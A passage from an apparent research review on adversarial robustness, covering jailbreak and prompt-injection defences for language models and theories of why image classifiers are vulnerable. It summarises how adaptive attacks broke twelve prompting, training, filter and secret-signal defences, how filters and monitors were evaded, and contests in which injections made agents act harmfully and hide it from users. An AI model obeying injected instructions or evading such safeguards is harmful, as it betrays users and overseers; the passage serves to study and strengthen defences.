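Others argue that the tests give the attacker too much knowledge. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) recounts how Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers from universities and industry, could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients, and summarised their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders do not have the model's weights and usually cannot query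 it, and they cannot change its input features freely because the features depend on one another. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

This evidence covers only what attackers have been seen to do, and attackers who succeed have little reason to publish their methods. An attacker may also be able to search effectively without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could use much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best.

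Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a traditional security principle which holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input are an acceptable secret. A fixed random vector added to every output is not secure, because an attacker who knows what the output should be can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

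They also give reasons for worst-case testing that apply even without an attacker. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas a deliberate search might find it. They also think a system that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats, although withstanding such changes does not show that it is safe.

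Kerckhoffs' principle justifies giving the tester full knowledge of the defence, but it doesn't establish which perturbations matter or how likely an attack is. A designer who claims robustness to every attack within a perturbation set has to show that the defence withstands the strongest one, whether or not criminals currently use it. Someone deciding whether to deploy the defence also has to consider how much it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Carlini and colleagues accept that even a small reduction may be too much if attacks are rare and the errors they cause do little harm.

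## Whether the pattern holds for language-model defences

Much of the research on adversarial attacks now concerns large language models, and it focuses mostly on jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for the user. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as an email account or a code editor.

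### What changes when the target is a language model

PGD changes a pixel value by a few 255ths at a time, but someone attacking a language model can only swap one token (a word or part of a word) for another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. A white-box attacker can still compute a gradient, but it describes the effect of changes smaller than any token swap, so it is only a rough guide to which swap will help. The best-known gradient attack, GCG, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find one string of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which gives these figures, describes such attacks as still unreliable.

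Language-model attacks also have no agreed perturbation set. For images, the set had to leave the correct class unchanged. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a jailbreak aims at an output the model should never produce, whatever the input. Nothing therefore limits how far the attacker may change the prompt, and researchers usually allow any text. When a defence fails against a new style of wording, the cause could be either a better search or a different kind of change. These were separate failures for images, but without an agreed set there is no clear way to tell them apart for language models.

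Testers also cannot use a check that exposes faulty attacks on image classifiers, which is to see whether the attack succeeds when given an unlimited budget. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that attacks on language models already have an unlimited budget and still fail without considerable human effort.

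Counting successful attacks is harder too, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's answers for set phrases, and most now use another language model to judge them. According to Rando and colleagues, many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score because the judge misses the same harmful answers that the filter lets through. Prompt injections are easier to score, since a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent a forbidden email.

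### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025, tested twelve defences from four families. The first family adds instructions or markers to the prompt to indicate which text the model should follow. The second trains the model on known attacks, and the third puts a separate filter before or after the model. The fourth relies on a secret signal, such as a hidden test task that a successful injection would disrupt.

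The researchers attacked each defence with one or more of four methods: gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, and human testers. Every method repeats the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result and building on the best attempts. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

| Family | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attack |
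|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | 90% to 94% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret signals | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| Secret signals | MELON | 95% |

These figures come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Data Sentinel's figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. That accuracy was about the same without the defence.

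Several of these failures resemble earlier ones in image recognition. MetaSecAlign let through only 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive ones, much as training on one-step examples had failed against PGD. The attacks on filters fooled the model and the filter together, as Carlini and Wagner's attacks had fooled image classifiers and their detectors. MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls again. The search succeeded 76% of the time without using information about this defence, by finding injections that took effect only in the real run. Using information about how MELON worked raised the rate to 95%.

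Attack success also depended on the underlying model. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the benchmark's fixed attack never worked, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Spotlighting reduced that to 47%, which seems inconsistent with the study's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. However, the search results varied a lot between runs, and the researchers expect that a larger search budget would break this model too. With PIGuard, the most resistant filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

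More than 500 people took part in the human tests, a contest with $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. In earlier attacks on image classifiers, simple algorithms far outperformed people.

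Nasr and colleagues conclude that designers should test defences by hand as well as automatically, and should not treat the paper's attacks as a new benchmark to beat. They also warn against trusting automatic scores. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked successful attacks themselves.

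### Whether the field can measure progress

Rando and colleagues argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems that researchers failed to solve in the previous decade. They apply the argument to six areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Some of these areas assume that the attacker can retrain the model. That assumption would be pointless for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. Evaluation is harder partly because companies change their models without notice, so a later test may not involve the same system.

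Rando and colleagues also answer four objections. The first is that the field has only become messier because it now studies real attackers instead of toy problems. They accept that attacks on real systems are worth demonstrating even when nobody can define the harm exactly, but say that scientific progress needs formal sub-problems. The second is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop because some outputs are never acceptable. They reply that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The third is that layers of safeguards protect users. They agree, but object that complicated and secret systems are difficult to test. The fourth is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

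Schwinn and colleagues propose making such sub-problems measurable by training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that failed to find it would reveal a weakness in the search. They would not need a judge, because the model either reveals the key or doesn't. The paper also suggests testing one kind of harm at a time and using open models that do not change.

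Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple test problems may miss important attacks. People have defeated most leading models with plain rewordings that automated attacks had not found. They also predicted that few outsiders would re-evaluate language-model defences, because of the computation required. The study of twelve defences appeared later the same year, but its team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it is weak evidence that university groups have the computing power for such work.

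### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence can be useful without stopping every attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version classified prompts and answers separately, and attackers got past it by disguising both. The new version classifies each answer together with its prompt. A classifier that uses the model's internal values and needs very little compute checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger one. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries, so a filter for a narrow topic need not make the model much less useful.

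Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. Testing of the earlier version found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, but if attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. The paid testers also found no attack that worked on every question against an intermediate version, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

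The filters can also make a successful attack less useful. Two attacks that disguised questions and answers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the size of the loss varies, so attackers may find disguises that lower the score less.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has measured how many hours experts need to jailbreak them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months, though the institute broke every system it tested. The protection was also narrow, as one model took about five hours to break for requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. In 2026 the institute's team needed about six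 hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Several hours of expert work will deter casual users from looking for a jailbreak, but a reusable one only has to be found once. The developer of a hosted model can then block it. CybersecAsia reports that after researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5, Anthropic claimed that an updated filter stopped that exploit more than 99% of the time. This figure is little evidence of how well the filter would stop a different exploit.

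How difficult prompt injection is for an attacker depends on how many attempts the system allows. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a steady rate, so participants were not running out of attacks. Attacking was easier in the contest than in most real cases, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

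A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in a separate test on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They describe this as a climb towards certainty, but if attempts were independent, the rate after a hundred would be

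$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

The much lower actual figure suggests that the model resists some attacks far more consistently than others.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The study of twelve defences left out plan-then-execute systems, in which a model chooses the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues expected the design of these systems to defeat their attack in most of the chosen scenarios. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

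*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains the division of labour that CaMeL builds on. One model plans and issues tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A second model reads that data but can only return values. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes. The first model plans to open the notes, extract the address and send the report. If an attacker has added an instruction to delete files, the agent does not carry it out, because the plan contains no deletion and the model reading the notes cannot use tools.

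The attacker could still change the address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and ordinary software checks the labels before a tool runs. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks, since some agents have to decide what to do next based on what they read.

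This approach avoids the problem of the missing perturbation set because it limits the agent's actions instead of the attacker's words. The protection therefore does not depend on recognising an attack. It can still fail if the rules are wrong, if a user pastes untrusted text into a trusted request, or if information leaks through a side channel. CaMeL's designers demonstrated side-channel leaks themselves.

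Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers have tested these systems mainly on fixed attacks, the same method that made earlier defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An informed attacker can always use the standard attacks too, so the 2.6% figure probably means the adaptive attack was weak. The test used one small model and one attack template. Narisetty and colleagues call the result consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to defeat than detectors.

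Researchers can also prove properties of such designs. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same rules, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. If a leak is a pair of secret values that an attacker can tell apart, the agent is secure when

$$\text{Leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \text{Leaks}(\text{reference agent}).$$

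For example, an assistant may send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains only the calendar leaks nothing new, because a genuine request would have obtained it too, but an injection that also obtains a password-reset code exposes something a genuine request would not.

Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. Removing the tools later leaves time for an injection to use them. The proof holds for any wording of the injection, but it assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when the model obeys is fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

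Like a certificate for an image classifier, the theorem does not show that the system is useful, which has to be tested separately. A system that blocks every action satisfies the definition, and an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message cannot reply to it. Dongol's framework also does not cover injections that do damage without leaking anything, or agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, since these agents have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow.

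## Explanations from what networks learn

CaMeL and similar systems limit what a deceived model can do, but they don't make the model harder to deceive. Researchers have looked for the cause of this vulnerability in the shape of the function a network computes, the data it learns from, and how it stores what it has learned. Almost all of their experiments use image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation is widely accepted.

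### Near-linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks are so non-linear that tiny pockets of error are scattered throughout image space. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear classifier, thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large shift in the score. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train.

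When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the network's logits changed almost linearly, and it kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of step sizes. Errors therefore fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. This would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, because a perturbation that points roughly along a second model's gradient is enough to fool that model too.

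Two models often choose the same wrong class for an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because every network resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They tested other models on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a linear classifier also got an example wrong, it chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. They attribute the RBF network's agreement to a linear component in its behaviour, but a shared tendency to confuse similar digits would also produce some agreement.

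If linearity is the cause, less linear models should resist attack. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM examples, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. It also generalised poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper networks with enough curvature to resist attack. Combining ordinary networks barely helped. An ensemble of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those made against a single member.

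Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that linearity can't explain why PGD succeeds so much more often than FGSM. The catastrophic overfitting that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied is also hard to explain by linearity, because those networks lost their robustness just as they became less linear. A nearly linear network can be robust if its gradients are small. Linearity therefore explains how small changes to the input add up, but not why training makes a network so sensitive to them.

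### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the claim that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. A larger image lets an attacker shift a linear score further, but the image's own contribution to the score grows in proportion. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and attacked a linear classifier at each size. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. However, random noise cancels out more in a larger image, so the gap between the effects of an attack and of noise still widens.

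They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. An attacker who follows the classifier's gradient turns the right half from black to grey and then white, which changes the image's true class.

Tanay and Griffin's alternative starts from the observation that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can separate the classes correctly and still lean so far towards a direction of low variation that it passes very close to every image. Suppose one class has $x_1 = 1$ and the other $x_1 = -1$, while $x_2$ varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.001. The scores

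$$s = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

both classify the data almost perfectly, because $x_2$ typically shifts the second score by just 0.1. An attacker has to change $x_1$ by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by changing $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.01.

The tilt of the decision boundary has little effect on accuracy on ordinary data. Tanay and Griffin calculate a case in which the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. In that case, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers.

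They attribute strong tilting to overfitting, in which the classifier fits noise in its training data by using directions in which the data vary little. Stronger regularisation, such as a larger penalty on the weights, should then prevent the worst adversarial examples, and it did in their experiments with linear classifiers. Their mathematics does not cover deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried one kind of weight penalty on a deep MNIST network and found that it either stopped the network from learning its training data or didn't help.

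Transferability is harder for this account to explain. If the tilt fits noise in one training set, a network trained on other images should have a different tilt, and adversarial examples should not transfer between the two networks as often as they do.

### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the sensitive directions carry real information. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict the correct class in ordinary images but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. The many weak features in Tramèr and Boneh's simple task are an example. People may not notice such patterns, but training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

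Their best-known experiment trains a network on images whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a training image from CIFAR-10, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Use PGD to change the image slightly until an ordinary network answers "cat".
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network from scratch on the result.
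5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, for example labelling every dog a horse. A network that learned from the visible animal would call clean dogs horses. The new network still classified 43.7% of the clean test images correctly, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for clean images.

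On this account, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same useful patterns from the data. The account also implies that a robust network must give up some predictive patterns, and adversarially trained networks do lose accuracy on clean images. A defence that hides gradients does not change the network's reliance on those patterns.

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations might also add faint robust features, which could explain some of the accuracy with random labels. The stricter version largely avoids this problem. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can also learn from unaltered images if their wrong labels are another network's mistakes. He described the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's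 errors, much as in distillation.

*Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) made the most direct challenge. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on them with the wrong labels learned nothing useful about clean images. He also described a task that had no non-robust features, yet a network trained on it was still vulnerable. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. Some evidently do and others don't, but these experiments don't show how common each kind is among the errors that an ordinary attack finds.

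### Leaving the data manifold

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture them as lying on a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training gives a network almost no information about inputs off this surface, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) develop this picture in detail in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They propose that during training the decision boundary first moves close to the sheet, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Every image ends up a short distance from the boundary, in a direction almost perpendicular to the sheet. The model explains why perturbations are small and resemble noise instead of the target class. According to Shamir and colleagues, adversarial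 training mainly deepens the dimples. They also offer their own explanation of how a network can learn from mislabelled adversarial images.

Some adversarial examples, however, lie on the data manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) searched for them there, using synthetic images whose manifold they knew and a learned approximation of the manifold for real images. They regard the errors they found as ordinary generalisation errors, and training on these examples improved accuracy on clean images. Unrestricted attacks usually did leave the manifold, so the results contradict only the claim that every adversarial example lies off it.

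If all the errors lay off the manifold, a purifier that moved each input back onto the manifold would remove them, but the attack on Defense-GAN showed that some would remain. Learning what ordinary images look like may not help either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model that had learned both to represent the distribution of MNIST digits and to classify them, and it misclassified 97.5% of the FGSM examples.

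### Features that share space

A more recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. A feature here is a property that the network detects and represents as a direction in its internal values. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. ResNet-18, for instance, has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 values. When the network reads feature $j$ from its internal values $\mathbf{h}$, it gets

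$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, \mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its direction, scaled to length 1. The sum is interference from other features.

Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others, with $\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i$ equal to 0.05 for each. An ordinary image that activates three of the others at a strength of 1 shifts the first feature's reading by 0.15. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 shifts it by 0.5. The network can tolerate interference from a few features at a time but fails when an attacker changes many together.

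Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied how rare the features were, because a network stores more features when few of them occur together. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition. It fell temporarily when the network arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement matters as well as the number. They then tested the reverse effect by training similar networks on adversarial examples, which reduced both the networks' vulnerability and the number of features they stored. Both the training and the main test used a one-step attack, which can give misleading results in deeper networks.

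Nobody can yet control superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it. They used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against perturbations of different sizes. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few learned features at a time. Reconstruction should be harder when more features share the same space. As expected, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. But this is only indirect evidence, because adversarial training may simplify a network's activity in other ways that make it easier to reconstruct.

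Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for clean images, 351 for PGD examples and 128 for FGSM examples. They interpret the increase under PGD as a sign that a longer search exploits more interference. But FGSM also fools most undefended networks, so an attack probably doesn't need to activate many extra features to cause an error.

### Interference and transfer

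Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a simpler task to predict the attack itself. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each. To raise the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$, the best change of a given Euclidean length is

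$$\delta \propto W_e^\top(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j),$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the direction from which the network reads class $k$. If the directions overlap, the best attack also changes evidence for classes that have nothing to do with $j$ or $k$.

The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak support, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A better test removed the compression by using as many dimensions as classes. In that test, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

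The same task offers one explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together and trained several networks on each kind of data. When the evidence was independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of adversarial examples transferred between them. When evidence for certain pairs of classes occurred together, 33% transferred. A pattern linking all the classes made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. If one arrangement is a rotated copy of another, the two networks have exactly the same best attack directions.

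Goodfellow and colleagues, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, and Stevinson and colleagues all trace transferability to shared data, but they disagree about what the models have in common. The networks with a transfer rate of 5% performed the same task using the same features, so in this setting networks must also store those features in similar arrangements for attacks to transfer often. Strong correlations in real images may be why attacks transfer between image classifiers as often as they do.

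Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The prediction therefore worked best when the layer severely constrained the network, which classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly with two dimensions. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have no such narrow layer and are still vulnerable, so overlap between class directions in the last layer is unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability, although features may interfere in earlier layers.

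Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause. If it is, making a network more robust would mean reducing superposition, which would leave it storing fewer features. A larger network could make up for this, which fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training needs large networks.

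### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues start from a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$, which they define as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that such sets contain many meaningless inputs. Their MNIST network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of images made of random noise. Training could reduce that figure to zero, but noise images altered by a single gradient step still fooled the network.

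To sample a perceptual manifold, Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the number of dimensions over which the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one of the main directions in the samples. Ten equal variances give a value of 10, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower limit for the networks, because an accurate estimate would need far too many samples.

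| Set of CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that an ordinary network assigns to one class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs that the most robust networks assign to one class | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the ordinary network's set spreads over almost the whole space. Salvatore and colleagues argue that every image must therefore lie close to every class. The spread was similar in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" spread over more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did those it matched to a string of random letters.

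The account predicts that robust networks will have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The samples looked like noise when the dimension was very high. A few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

These results show a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. An ordinary network accepts random noise after a tiny change, so its samples keep nearly all of the noise's original spread. A robust network requires a much larger change, which overwrites more of the noise, so the distance travelled and the measured dimension are not independent evidence. Robustness can also improve a lot while the dimension stays high. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016,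 depending on the class.

Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified model in which the accepted inputs form an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises to the maximum, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only

$$3072 \times \left(\frac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.0.$$

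The model shows why a higher dimension would bring a class closer, but it doesn't bring the class close enough for the usual attack.

### Robust networks and human categories

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will remain until the set of images that networks accept is as low-dimensional as the set people recognise. But a network that resists small perturbations may still not classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

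Researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which made two robust classifiers confidently disagree. For example, one answered "lion" and the other "race car". The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not have affected it. Ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

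Exactly one of the two targeted classifiers agrees with any given choice, so the design guarantees that the four classifiers average about 50%. Individual classifiers could still have scored higher or lower, so the result does show that none was clearly closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues' results for 17 other robust classifiers, which they did not use to make the pictures, are better evidence of a general mismatch. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

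Among those 17, agreement with people did not rise significantly with robust accuracy, whereas Salvatore and colleagues obtained recognisable samples from their most robust networks. This apparent conflict may arise because Reznik and colleagues compared only highly ranked robust classifiers, while Salvatore and colleagues also included networks with little or no robustness. Another possible reason is that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only near its training images, and many of the generated pictures were far from any photograph.

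### Which explanations compete

Several of these hypotheses describe different parts of one process. The data may contain weak but useful patterns, a network with limited capacity may store them in overlapping directions, and its nearly linear layers may add up their effects. Most of the resulting perturbations would move images off the data manifold, because natural images rarely activate features in the combinations an attacker needs. A high-dimensional perceptual manifold could be a result of this process rather than a separate cause.

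Boundary tilting and superposition lead to conflicting predictions about regularisation. Tanay and Griffin expect stronger regularisation to reduce strong adversarial examples, while Stevinson and colleagues warn that common forms of it may increase vulnerability. They base this warning on an experiment with vision transformers, in which increasing a weight penalty made the networks use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation between predicted and actual attack effects from 0.14 to 0.79. The experiment measured how well interference predicted the form of the attacks, not whether more attacks succeeded, so it does not show which prediction is right.

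The non-robust-features and superposition accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, fragility depends on how easily an attacker can reverse the pattern in the image. According to Stevinson and colleagues, it depends on which other features share the feature's space in the network, so the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another. Giving a network enough room to store every feature separately would distinguish the two accounts. The network should remain vulnerable if patterns in the data are the cause, but most of the vulnerability should disappear if superposition is. Researchers have run this test with synthetic data, and the adversarial examples vanished, but they cannot yet run it with photographs.

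The perceptual-manifold account also needs an experiment that deliberately reduces the dimension, because none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to do so. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) may come closest in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They train a network one layer at a time to keep images of the same class close together and different classes apart, which shapes the network's internal values rather than the set of inputs it accepts. Their networks kept more accuracy than ordinary ones under FGSM and random noise, but both are weak tests.

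## Proved limits from geometry, data and computation

The explanations so far mostly come from experiments on trained networks. Other researchers have looked for proofs that hold whatever network a designer chooses. They have shown that some tasks have no robust classifier, and that on others one exists but learning it takes far more data, a much larger network or an impractical amount of computation. Each proof depends on assumptions about the data that real images may not satisfy.

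### Rare errors that are close to everything

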